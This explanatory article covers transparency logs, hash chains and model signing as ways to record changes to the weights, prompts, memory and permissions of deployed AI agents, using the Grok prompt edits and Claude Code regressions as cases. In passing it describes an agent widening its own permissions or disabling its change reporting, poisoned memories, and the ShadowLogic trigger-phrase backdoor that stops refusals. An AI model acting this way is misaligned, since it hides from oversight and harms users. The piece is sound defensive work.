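# Transparency logs for weight updates and permission changes in deployed AI agents

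## What can change in a deployed agent and what a public log promises

A transparency log is a public, append-only list of entries with cryptographic proofs of its contents. Outsiders can detect when the operator deletes, rewrites or hides an entry. Web browsers have relied on such logs for years to monitor the certificates that identify websites. Logs of the same design now cover software releases and AI models, according to *Transparency Logs*, a guide from the transparency.dev project, which maintains open-source code for building logs.

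A persistent agent is an AI system that acts through tools and keeps state, such as memory or adapted weights, from one session to the next. It can change substantially after release while keeping the same name, and its users mostly learn of a change when the company announces it. A public log could help by recording each change to the agent's weights, memory or permissions so that outsiders can check the record. How much it helps depends on whether the entries are complete and whether anything links them to the agent that is running.

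One well-documented unannounced change affected Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In mid-May 2025, Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the statement that xAI then posted. In it, xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes. xAI named nobody and gave no technical detail. Users could see that something was wrong, but they had to rely on xAI's account of what had changed and when.

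xAI promised to publish its system prompts from then on. That is still unusual. Of the eight developers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), only xAI and Anthropic published any, and Anthropic's cover its web and mobile apps but not the interface through which other companies build on its models.

### The parts that can change

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, classes a system as "always-on" if its identity survives restarts, it owns lasting state that it can modify, and it uses that state in later actions. Running continuously is neither necessary nor sufficient. An agent that wakes once a day qualifies if it uses state saved the day before, but one that runs without pause and wipes its state between requests does not.

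Six parts of a persistent agent can change after release, and different hands change them.

| Part | What it is | Who or what usually changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | The numbers a model learned in training; one saved set is a model version | The developer |
| Adapters | A small set of extra weights on top of the base model | The developer, a customer, or an automatic training job |
| Serving code | The software that assembles the model's input, runs the model and handles its output | The developer's engineers |
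| System instructions | Standing text that the model receives ahead of the user's words | The developer, or the company that deploys the agent |
| Memory | Facts, preferences and learned procedures that last between sessions | Mostly the agent itself |
| Tools and permissions | The programs the agent can call, the credentials it holds and the limits on their use | Users, administrators and tool suppliers |

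An agent can behave quite differently without any change to its weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a month of complaints about the company's coding agent to three changes in the software around the model. On 4 March engineers lowered the default reasoning effort and told users so inside the product. On 26 March they shipped code meant to clear the agent's old reasoning once, after an idle hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, so the agent kept losing track of why it had done things. On 16 April they added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of replies, and wider testing then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. The changes lasted 34, 15 and 4 days respectively.

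Anthropic had access to its own source code, but at first it still found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and its internal tests did not initially reproduce the problems. Outsiders have much less to go on. tairc's *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* gives the example of a public agency that tests a model on Friday and gets different answers on Monday. Some model names always refer to one version, but others, such as Google's "latest" names, are aliases that the provider can point at a new release. If the agency used an alias and kept no version record, it cannot tell an update from an altered tool, random variation or a flaw in its own test. Testing an agent from outside can show that its answers differ, but it rarely establishes what changed.

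Memory and permissions pose a separate difficulty because they often change without anyone at the company touching them. Ding and colleagues describe how an agent can, over many ordinary turns, come to treat a stored preference for fast checkout as permission to skip the confirmation step on a purchase, even though nobody granted that permission. Research on this is thin, with only 72 of the 435 works discussing what authorises a stored item to influence an action.

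### Hashes, signatures and ordinary audit logs

Any public record of these parts needs a compact way to refer to them. A hash function provides one by turning a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes whether the input is one line of instructions or several hundred gigabytes of weights. Changing a single bit of the input gives an unrelated output, and the whole design assumes that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. Two people who have the same hash therefore know they mean the same file without either having to send it. Different hashes show that two files differ, but not how they differ or whether the difference matters, because correcting a typo and retraining a model both just produce a new hash.

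A digital signature uses a private key and a matching public key. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the private key signed exactly that message. A valid signature doesn't show that the message is true, but the signer cannot plausibly deny signing it later, except by saying that someone stole the key.

Hashes and signatures alone don't stop a company from altering its own audit log, the internal record of who did what and when. The company stores that record and decides who sees it. Anyone who controls the machine can rewrite the file and recompute the hashes, and if the signing key is on the same machine, they can also sign the result.

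The 2011 break-in at DigiNotar is one example. DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that signs certificates to confirm that a given key belongs to a given website. According to *Black Tulip* (2012), the investigation report by the security firm Fox-IT, an intruder reached the outer web servers on 17 June and created the first fraudulent certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the rogue certificates it knew about, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem, but it had missed a certificate for google.com. Attackers used that certificate for weeks to intercept traffic from roughly 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran, until someone posted it publicly on 28 August.

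Fox-IT identified 531 rogue certificates but could not confirm that the list was complete. The intruder had taken over all eight servers that issued certificates, and the logs were stored on those same servers, where investigators found signs of tampering. Investigators could still use a suspicious log entry as a clue, but they could not conclude from a lack of such entries that nothing had happened.

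Publishing the record helps, but less than it seems to. In July 2025, two months after xAI began posting its prompts, Grok produced a run of antisemitic posts. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that an update to "an upstream code path" had brought back old instructions for 16 hours. The developer Simon Willison compared that explanation with the public prompt history. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, he points out that the history doesn't include one of the lines xAI blamed, which described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". A changelog updated by hand, as xAI's was, contains only what its publisher remembers or chooses to add.

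### What Certificate Transparency requires

The DigiNotar affair led Laurie and Langley, two Google engineers, to propose a different kind of record. They wanted to make it impossible, or at least very difficult, for an authority to issue a certificate for a domain without the owner's knowledge. At the time, browsers trusted several hundred authorities, and any of them could vouch for any site. *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability* (Laurie and Langley, 2011) describes the proposal, and *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) specifies the protocol it became.

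Under that protocol, an authority or the website's owner submits each certificate to a log, together with the chain of certificates linking it to a recognised root. Submitting the full chain prevents the authority from avoiding blame by logging only part of it. The log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay (24 hours in current practice). The website then presents the timestamp to each visitor's browser. An authority may also log an advance version of a certificate before issuing it, and signing that version counts as issuing the certificate itself.

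Browsers, rather than the protocol itself, pressure certificate authorities to log certificates. They reject any certificate that arrives without valid timestamps, which makes an unlogged certificate useless to its owner. Chrome has enforced this for all new certificates since 2018 and desktop Firefox since 2025. The software people use to reach agents over the internet has no comparable check, so it connects to an agent even when the agent's current weights or instructions are missing from a log. Anyone adapting the protocol to agents has to add such a check or work without one.

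### Four checks under one name

People who speak of "verifying" a log can mean any of four things, and transparency.dev warns that it is easy to do some of them and believe the job finished. Applied to an entry that records a new permission for an agent, they are:

1. Inclusion: the entry really is in the log.
2. Growth: the log has only added entries since the last look, and has not altered or dropped any.
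3. A common view: everyone who reads the log sees the same entries. A log that shows different histories to different people presents a split view.
4. Legitimacy: the permission is one that the right person meant to grant.

Inclusion, growth and the common view are tests of the log's operator. If readers carry out all three, they no longer have to trust the operator, and a Merkle tree (a tree of hashes) lets them do so with little computation. No proof about the log can show that its content is legitimate, so a false entry can stay in a flawless log for ever. transparency.dev compares the situation to security cameras in a shop, where footage that nobody watches can help reconstruct a theft afterwards but can't prevent it.

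Who can judge whether a log entry is legitimate depends on the claim it contains. Only the domain owner can judge a web certificate, because only they know which certificates they requested. In the log for the Go programming language, anyone can check that no version of a software module appears with two different hashes. A log for agents would contain both kinds of entry. Any reader could notice one model version listed with two hashes, but the user may be the only one who knows whether the agent had permission to read their email.

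### What "detectable" means

Claims about logs are easy to exaggerate, so "detectable" needs a definition. A change is detectable if a named party, running a stated check within a stated time, obtains evidence of it.

For a fraudulent web certificate every term has a value. The party is the domain owner, and the check is to read all new entries and look for the domain's name. The evidence is the certificate itself, which carries the authority's signature. The time has an upper bound, which is the sum of three delays:

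time to detection ≤ *s* + *m* + *p*

Here *s* is the time between the change taking effect and someone submitting it to the log, *m* is the merge delay, and *p* is the time between the reader's visits to the log. Browsers keep *s* at or below zero by rejecting certificates that no log has accepted. If the merge delay is 24 hours and the owner checks the log every hour, they learn of a new certificate within 25 hours.

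For agents, the difficult term is *s*, because it has no limit if the agent can run with a change that nobody has submitted. The sum then has no limit either. The merge delay matters too. Grok's July fault was over in 16 hours, so under the rules for web certificates it could have ended before an entry had to appear. The three Claude Code changes lasted long enough for a daily log to record them. A log for agents could promise a shorter delay, at some loss of reliability. Laurie explains in *Certificate Transparency*, a later article on the system's design, that operators need the delay to bring their copies into agreement, even when software errors occur.

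By this definition, the May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt was not detectable from outside. Thousands of people may have noticed its effects, but no check available to them would have produced evidence of the edit itself.

A public log makes changes detectable but does not prevent them. Laurie and colleagues write that their certificate logs "do not themselves prevent misissue", and a logged change to an agent takes effect whether or not anyone objects. Logging also does not guarantee that anyone will notice a problem or fix it. A domain owner may never check the log, or may find a misissued certificate that the authority refuses to revoke.

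### Who might want to hide a change

Many unannounced changes are accidents, like the bug in Claude Code, and a log can expose those too. But the design must also hold up against someone who wants a change kept hidden. There are five possible adversaries of this kind.

The developer is the most powerful of them, because it controls most of the parts in the table and would normally write the log entries too. It can leave a change out, or log one configuration and run another. An insider has narrower access and may be breaking the developer's rules. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025), xAI blamed an employee for an earlier edit in February 2025 that briefly made Grok censor sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An insider can hide a change by not logging it if staff add entries by hand,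 but must also defeat the deployment system if that system writes an entry whenever a prompt goes live.

An outside intruder can do whatever the machines they capture can do. At DigiNotar, the intruder issued certificates and deleted database records, but could not have reached copies of a public log on other people's computers. An intruder who steals a signing key can still submit entries that look proper, and only the check for legitimacy will expose them.

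The log's operator could help any of these people. Laurie and Langley considered an operator who colludes with a certificate authority and issues a false proof of inclusion. A browser might accept the proof until somebody compares it with the public log. The operator's signature is then evidence against the operator, and browsers stop trusting that log. A developer that runs its own log could issue a false proof without colluding with anyone.

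The last party that can make changes is the agent itself, which writes its own memory and may hold credentials that let it widen its own permissions. These changes can be harmful even if the agent intends no harm. Ding and colleagues describe poisoned memories that enter in one ordinary session and take effect much later, after the attacker has gone. If the agent can also write to, or switch off, the software that reports its changes, the record has the same weakness as DigiNotar's log files, which were kept on machines the intruder controlled.

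## How an append-only log proves its contents

A Merkle tree lets a reader check a log without downloading all of it and comparing it with an old copy, which few readers would do for a log with a billion entries. The tree reduces the whole log to a single 32-byte hash, called the root. Short proofs can then show that the log with that root contains a given entry, or that it was made only by adding entries to the end of a log with an earlier root.

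### Building the tree

The 2013 specification of Certificate Transparency, which engineers usually call by its number, RFC 6962, defines the tree with two formulas. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, keep both. The first turns an entry into a leaf hash, and the second joins two hashes into one:

leaf = H(0x00 ‖ entry)

node = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

H is the hash function, usually SHA-256. The sign ‖ means that one string of bytes follows another, and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values 0 and 1.

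Those two bytes stop anyone from passing off a node as an entry. Without them, if c and d were the leaf hashes of two entries, their parent node would be H(c ‖ d), which is also the hash of a single entry consisting of the 64 bytes c ‖ d. An operator could then claim, under the same root, either that the log held the two entries or that it held the single meaningless one. With the prefixes, the input for a leaf always starts with 0 and the input for a node with 1, so the two inputs are never the same.

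To hash a list of *n* entries, the log splits it after the first *k*, where *k* is the largest power of two smaller than *n*. It hashes each part by the same rule and combines the two results into one hash. Seven entries split into four and three, and the three split into two and one. The number of entries fixes the shape of the tree, so the operator cannot rearrange it.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that records an agent's tool calls and fills any gap in an incomplete tree by repeating the last leaf. Under this rule, unlike the RFC 6962 rule, a list of three entries has the same root as the same list with its third entry repeated. A verifier can still tell the two lists apart, but only by checking the sequence numbers in the records.

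### A log of seven changes

Consider a log that records seven changes to one agent.

| Entry | Change | Leaf hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First model version goes live | a |
| 2 | Developer revises the system instructions | b |
| 3 | Developer replaces the adapter | c |
| 4 | Agent gains permission to read email | d |
| 5 | Engineers update the serving code | e |
| 6 | Agent gains a calendar tool | f |
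| 7 | Agent gains permission to make payments | j |

The tree above these entries looks like this:

```
                 root
               /       \
           k               l
         /   \           /   \
       g       h       i       j
      / \     / \     / \      |
     a   b   c   d   e   f     |
     |   |   |   |   |   |     |
     1   2   3   4   5   6     7
```

Suppose a customer has the root and a copy of entry 4, and wants to know whether that entry is in the log. The log sends an inclusion proof of three hashes: c, g and l. The customer computes the rest:

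d = H(0x00 ‖ entry 4)

h = H(0x01 ‖ c ‖ d)

k = H(0x01 ‖ g ‖ h)

root = H(0x01 ‖ k ‖ l)

If the last line matches the root the customer already had, entry 4 is in the log. The entry's position and the size of the log determine which hash goes on the left at each step. The customer doesn't need to see the other six entries.

A consistency proof is for someone who looked at the log earlier. Say a journalist saved the root, H(0x01 ‖ g ‖ c), when the log had three entries. Now the log has seven entries and a new root, and the operator sends the hashes c, d, g and l. The journalist rebuilds the old root from g and c, then uses those two hashes with d and l to compute h, k and the new root. If the results match the saved root and the log's new root, the first three entries are the same in both trees.

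The proof is sometimes much shorter. If the journalist had saved the root at size 4, that root would have been k, which is still a node in the larger tree, so the proof would contain only l.

Suppose the operator rewrites entry 2 to conceal a line in the old instructions. That changes b, and therefore g, k and the root. The operator still has to send the journalist a value for g. The original g rebuilds only the old root, and the altered g rebuilds only the new one. To pass both tests, the operator would need two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, which nobody knows how to find.

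A saved root can reveal changes only to the entries it covers. If the operator rewrites entry 4 instead, the journalist's check still passes, because the first three entries haven't changed. Someone who saved a root at size 4 or later would detect the change. A newcomer with no earlier root would detect neither alteration, since the rewritten log is still a valid tree.

### How the proofs grow

An inclusion proof needs at most one hash per level of the tree, or about log₂(*n*) hashes for *n* entries. A billion entries make 30 levels, so with 32-byte hashes the proof is at most 30 × 32 = 960 bytes. Doubling the number of entries raises that limit by 32 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash than an inclusion proof, or 992 bytes for a billion entries.

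In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built a system that records what agents do on a personal computer. At 10,000 entries, Zhang measured inclusion proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, which fits the formula.

### Why a hash chain is not enough

A hash chain is a simpler structure in which each entry stores the hash of the entry before it. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on a logging system for agents, traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. A chain exposes the same alterations as a tree. If the operator rewrites entry 2, the hash stored in entry 3 no longer matches. Correcting that hash changes entry 3, so the hash stored in entry 4 no longer matches either, and so on up to the head, which is the hash of the latest entry.

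The structures differ in how much a reader has to download.

| Check | Hash chain | Merkle tree, one billion entries |
|---|---|---|
| Is this entry in the log? | Every later entry | At most 30 hashes |
| Has the log only grown since my last visit? | Every entry since that visit | At most 31 hashes |
| Is every entry legitimate? | The whole log | The whole log |

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, by Crosby and Wallach, gives figures for the first row, using a log of 80 million events. Showing that a randomly chosen event was in a chain might take 800 MB of data, while their tree-based prototype needed 3 KB. The last row is the same for chains and trees, so a tree saves nothing for a monitor, which reads every entry anyway. A tree helps a customer check one permission from a phone without reading other people's entries.

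Many products and prototypes that promise a "tamper-evident" record of an agent's actions are hash chains kept by the agent's operator. Nobody seems to have counted them, but examples are easy to find. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Python package that writes an agent's tool calls, data access and approvals into such a chain. An operator can delete a day of entries and recompute the later hashes, and the file will still pass its own check. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026), which describes a screening tool for AI-written genome-editing plans, acknowledges the same weakness in the tool's audit log. It also points out that an administrator can cut off the end of the log, because the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain.

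Convenience probably explains much of this. Adding halo-record to an agent takes one line of code and no outside organisation. Its author, Brian Kuan, told Zorz that vendors volunteer for such logs "because it closes deals". The logs are "tamper-evident" in a narrow sense, since anyone who saved an old head can catch a rewrite, but no one outside can if the operator holds the only copy of the head.

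Switching to a Merkle tree doesn't fix that. Zhang's system uses the RFC 6962 tree, and Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the computer can stop the program, edit the stored entries and rebuild the tree. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the general point that readers still have to trust an operator who runs the log within its own systems. Someone other than the operator has to hold an earlier root. The tree lets this person store a few dozen bytes and check a kilobyte on each visit, instead of keeping up with the entire log.

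A hash structure cannot reveal that an event was never logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which a hash chain kept by the agent's own software flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

### Signed tree heads

Anyone can compute a root, so the operator has to sign it before it can serve as evidence. A signed tree head contains the time, the number of entries, the root and the operator's signature over all three. If two signed heads from one log cannot both belong to the same append-only list, the pair shows that the operator misbehaved, and anyone can verify the inconsistency.

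Version 2.0 of the protocol, by Laurie and colleagues, requires the operator to sign a fresh head at least once per merge delay, even when the log has no new entries, so that a reader can tell a quiet log from a stalled one. It also requires a limit on how often the operator signs new heads, because an operator who could sign one for every request could give each reader a unique head and use it to track them.

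*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), an essay by the programmer Russ Cox, describes how a reader's software can check a log. The software stores the size and root of the latest head it has accepted. It replaces that head with a newer one only after checking a consistency proof, and it accepts an entry only with an inclusion proof. An operator can still deceive that reader with a separate history, but must then maintain that history forever, because the software will reject any head that doesn't extend it.

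### The promise to include an entry

The signed timestamp that a certificate log returns on submission is weaker than an inclusion proof, because it records only the operator's promise to add the entry within the maximum merge delay. To keep that promise, the operator must give the entry a position, compute the new root and sign it before the delay runs out. Until then, nobody can tell whether an operator that hasn't added the entry is slow or dishonest. If the log still cannot produce an inclusion proof after the delay, the timestamp is evidence that the operator broke its promise.

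Honest operators have broken the promise too. Let's Encrypt is a non-profit certificate authority that also runs logs. Its *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports several incidents in which important logs exceeded their permitted delay. Browsers can stop trusting a log that does this.

A newer design, the static log, removes the cause. It holds each submission briefly, adds it to the tree in a batch, and only then returns the timestamp, which includes the entry's position. Submitters wait slightly longer, but the operator no longer has to promise to add the entry later. This weakens the case for a long merge delay, which Laurie had defended as giving operators time to synchronize their copies of the log.

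Chrome allows static logs a merge delay of up to one minute. In *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (2025), a mailing-list discussion, Luke Valenta asked why the limit wasn't zero. Matthew McPherrin answered that a log could assign an entry its position first and publish the new tree head a little later.

With hourly checks, shortening the log's delay to one minute cuts the maximum time to detect a change to an agent from 25 hours to 61 minutes, as long as the developer submits the change before it takes effect. A static log would have shown an entry for Grok's 16-hour fault almost immediately if somebody had submitted one.

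### Logs as static files

Static logs also changed how readers get their proofs. Under RFC 6962, a server looks up the hashes for each request and assembles a proof. Aas writes that Let's Encrypt kept this data in a relational database at a yearly cloud cost approaching seven figures, and that readers repeatedly overloaded it by trying to download everything.

The newer design cuts the tree into tiles. A full tile is a file of 256 hashes from one level of the tree, takes up about 8 KB, and never changes. Readers fetch the tiles they need and build the proof themselves. transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs* stresses that tiling changes only how readers get the data, not the hashing or the proofs.

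Tiles increase the download needed for a single check. In a log of 100 million entries, a proof takes 27 hashes, or 864 bytes, but *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* puts the tiled download at three full tiles and a fragment, roughly 24 KB. In return, ordinary web storage can serve the files, and readers can reuse tiles they already have. Anyone can also run a copy of the log, and readers need not trust whoever runs it, because every tile has to hash up to the signed root. A developer could therefore publish a log of agent changes on a plain file server, and outsiders with copies could keep the log readable if the developer took that server down.

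The web has largely accepted the design. Let's Encrypt planned to shut down its RFC 6962 logs in February 2026, and its page *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now describes them in the past tense. Chrome had required every certificate to have a timestamp from at least one RFC 6962 log. In *Discussion*, DeBlasio (2025) proposed on behalf of Chrome's team to drop that rule, since three operators already had approved static logs and many of the main monitors could read them.

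### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash or forge a signature without the private key.

If the first assumption failed, a developer could prepare two adapters with the same hash, one harmless and one harmful. It could log the hash, show reviewers the harmless file and run the harmful one, and every inclusion and consistency proof would still pass. Replacing someone else's entry is harder because the attacker must match a hash they did not choose. Hash functions usually become vulnerable to the first attack well before the second.

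SHA-1 was a reasonable choice of hash function in 1995, but in 2017 researchers demonstrated a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-1 hash. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* predicts that SHA-256 will eventually be broken too. In the design by Laurie and colleagues, a certificate log cannot change its hash function after it opens, so the operator has to close the log, publish a final signed tree head and start another. If a record is meant to last as long as a persistent agent, the final root has to be saved in many places while people still trust the old hash function.

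If the signature scheme failed, an attacker could submit entries in the developer's name and forge tree heads that make an honest operator look guilty. A guilty operator could also dismiss real tree heads as forgeries. Rewriting past entries would still be difficult, because readers who had saved earlier roots could compare hashes without signatures. But they would have trouble convincing anyone else where their saved roots came from.

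These assumptions came under new scrutiny on 2 December 2026, when US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive government networks to remove several algorithms, including some that websites and software publishers commonly use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA did not say in its guidance that those algorithms were broken. The next day, an official of Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new and valid but declined to identify the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

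On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly stated that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, a set of newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

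Log operators therefore can't tell whether their algorithms are affected. The official advice is to move to the post-quantum standards, which cover signatures and key exchange. That suggests a problem with signatures or encryption rather than with hash functions such as SHA-256, but neither the companies nor the agencies have said so.

Witnesses, the independent parties that countersign tree heads, have mostly used Ed25519 signatures, which a large quantum computer could break. *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a specification from the open cryptography project C2SP, now recommends the post-quantum scheme ML-DSA-44 for new deployments, although its signatures are far larger. The companion *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* makes the same recommendation for witnesses. Neither document requires the change, and the first still defines an Ed25519 format.

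Post-quantum signature schemes can also have weaknesses. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, another such scheme, though no production system depended on it. ML-DSA relies on problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Matishak and Martin quote Anthropic as saying that its separate results from late November "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" but have no practical consequences for current systems. The NSA left its lattice-based standards unchanged.

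As a precaution, an operator could sign each tree head with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA-44, since the witness protocol lets a head carry several signatures. A reader who required both signatures would be safe unless both schemes failed.

### When the verifier is wrong

Sound cryptography is little use if the program that checks the proofs has a bug. *The Agent Record* (2026), the 1F916 Protocol Project's draft specification for logs about AI agents, reports a serious bug in the project's own verifier. To check a proof, the verifier climbs the tree one level at a time, halving the tree's size at each step until the size reaches zero. The programmers had halved it with a bit shift, which moves a number's binary digits one place to the right.

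In JavaScript and some other programming languages, a bit shift first cuts the number down to 32 bits. For a tree with 2³² + 1 entries, just over four billion, the number then appears to reach zero much too early. The loop stopped before the step that ties the old root to the new tree, but the final test still passed. An attacker could forge both inclusion and consistency proofs with almost no effort.

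An attacker wouldn't need a log that large, because the verifier takes the size from the tree head, and a dishonest operator can sign a head with any size in it. A monitor that downloaded the entries would notice that four billion were missing, but a customer checking a single proof would not.

The draft now requires verifiers to use integer division and to reject sizes too large for their programming language to represent exactly. They must also reject any hash that isn't 64 lowercase hexadecimal characters, because programs repair malformed hashes in different ways and could then accept different proofs. The project found the shift bug when it audited its own code, after two outside reviewers had found other faults. It wants two independent teams to write verifiers from the specification alone and reach identical verdicts on a fixed set of tests. As of August 2026, nobody had done so.

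## Recording changes to weights and serving configuration

Each entry in a Merkle tree is a string of bytes, so a developer who logs a model has to choose bytes to represent it. A large model is a directory of files. Most are weight files, called shards, and the rest include a configuration file and a tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers the model works on. The directory for the open model Llama 3.1 405B takes up nearly 2.3 TB. No public log could hold that much data for every update, and a company that keeps its weights secret would refuse to submit them. The log entry therefore holds a single hash that covers the whole directory.

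### From many files to one entry

Free software for this exists. In April 2025 Google announced the first stable version of a model-signing library, developed with NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). By default it uses Sigstore, a public service for signing software and logging the signatures. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, describe the procedure:

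1. The library hashes every file in the directory. It can cut a large file into chunks of 1 GB, C₁ to Cₙ, and compute H(H(C₁) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ)), so that a computer can work on many chunks at once.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists the path and hash of each file.
3. The publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties a newly made key to that account, typically for ten minutes.
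4. The library signs the manifest with the new key, which the publisher never needs again.
5. It submits the signature, the certificate and the hash to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. Rekor returns an inclusion proof, and the publisher posts all of this next to the model as one small file.

A user who downloads the model repeats the hashing and checks the result against that file. The chunked hash of a file differs from its ordinary SHA-256 hash, so both sides have to use the same method and chunk size.

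Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates signing the model directory of Granite, a small IBM model. When the user then deletes one configuration file, verification fails even though the weights are unchanged. Signing each file separately would be weaker, because an attacker could combine files from different versions and every signature would still be valid.

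### What a model signature proves

A valid signature with an entry in Rekor shows that someone in control of a named account published exactly these bytes, but that person may be an intruder. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. If an intruder signs from a stolen account, the real publisher can find the resulting log entry by searching for their own name.

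The signature does not show how the publisher made the model or what the model does. *Proof of retention*, a proposal for publicly registering the fingerprints of retired models, acknowledges that a lab could register a file of zeros and keep that instead. Only an auditor who had inspected the real model could detect the substitution. A signature also does not show that anyone is running the signed files. Showing that requires evidence from the machines that serve the model.

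A signed model may also have no public record. The library accepts an ordinary private key or a company certificate instead of Sigstore, and the resulting file then contains no log entry.

As of 2026, the known users are mostly companies that distribute models for others to run. NVIDIA signs models in NGC, its online catalogue. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) lists a tool donated by Red Hat that checks model signatures before a model starts on a cluster of servers. This tool is the closest equivalent to a browser's refusal of unlogged certificates, but whoever runs the cluster decides whether to install it. Uptake may be slow, since Meiklejohn and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face use an older kind of signing that the site has long offered. They want sites like Hugging Face to sign uploads by default.

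### A chain of weight updates

Signing each release suits a model that changes a few times a year. Some agents keep training while in use, and Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, proposes a chain of hashes for them:

h₀ = Hash(W₀)

hₜ = Hash(Wₜ ‖ hₜ₋₁ ‖ Hash(Bₜ))

Wₜ is the full set of weights after update *t*, and Bₜ is the batch of data used in that update. Each hash depends on the current weights, the latest data, and all earlier weights and data. Nagaraj calls this a "Merkle Weight Chain", but it is a hash chain with no Merkle tree.

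Nagaraj claims that a validator who checks only the last hash can certify that the entire history is intact. To test this, Nagaraj trained a toy model with 24 weights for ten steps, then added 0.01 to the weights recorded at step 3 and recomputed the chain. All eight hashes from step 3 to step 10 changed.

The claim holds against that kind of later rewriting, provided the validator received h₁₀ before the alteration. But to check h₁₀, the validator has to recompute it from every Wₜ and every batch, so somebody must store a full copy of the model for each update. Replacing Wₜ with Hash(Wₜ) in the formula would ease this. The validator could then check the links using 32-byte values and ask for the full weights only where a step is in doubt.

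The claim fails against an entry that was false from the start. Suppose the company deploys W₃ but feeds a harmless set of weights, W₃′, into the formula:

h₃ = Hash(W₃′ ‖ h₂ ‖ Hash(B₃))

Every later hash builds on this one. A validator who asks for the files receives W₃′, recomputes the chain and gets a match. The formula also doesn't test whether training on B₃ would turn W₂ into W₃′. Someone would have to repeat the training to find out.

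Nagaraj's proof covers only changes made after the company computed the hash. The second half of the paper drops the assumption of honest reporting. In the simplest attack, the company keeps training, declares the model static and sends no records. Nagaraj accepts that the records alone cannot expose this. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a similar chain for training runs and also checks that the last entry matches the trained model. An auditor who holds the real model could use this check to catch a false final entry, but not a false one in the middle.

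Certificate logs must sign a statement even when nothing has changed. If developers similarly had to sign a statement of an agent's current configuration every day, hiding an update would be riskier, because it would require signing a false statement that a whistleblower or a later inspection could expose.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, suggest that the developer keep a "model ledger", a Merkle tree with one leaf for each model version. Whenever a server loads a model into memory, it hashes the model and looks for the hash in the ledger. Other systems keep copies of the hashes they have seen and periodically check that the ledger still contains them, so an attacker would have to compromise many machines to remove a hash.

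The proposal takes up a few paragraphs of an appendix and is meant to help a developer catch thieves inside its own data centre. Outsiders would benefit only if the developer published the tree heads and gave them some reason to believe that the servers perform the check. A model would also pass the check if it matched any version ever entered in the ledger, including one withdrawn as unsafe. A server could catch this by comparing the model with only the latest entry.

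### Why the weights are not enough

Even a perfect record of weights would miss many changes in behaviour. Many model files also contain a computation graph, the list of operations that the computer performs with the weights. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) altered the graphs of two small models without changing the trained weights. When a prompt contained a secret phrase, the altered models stopped refusing many harmful requests. The attack's success rate on a standard set of such requests rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 and 70% for Llama 3.2, while responses took only 1.2% longer.

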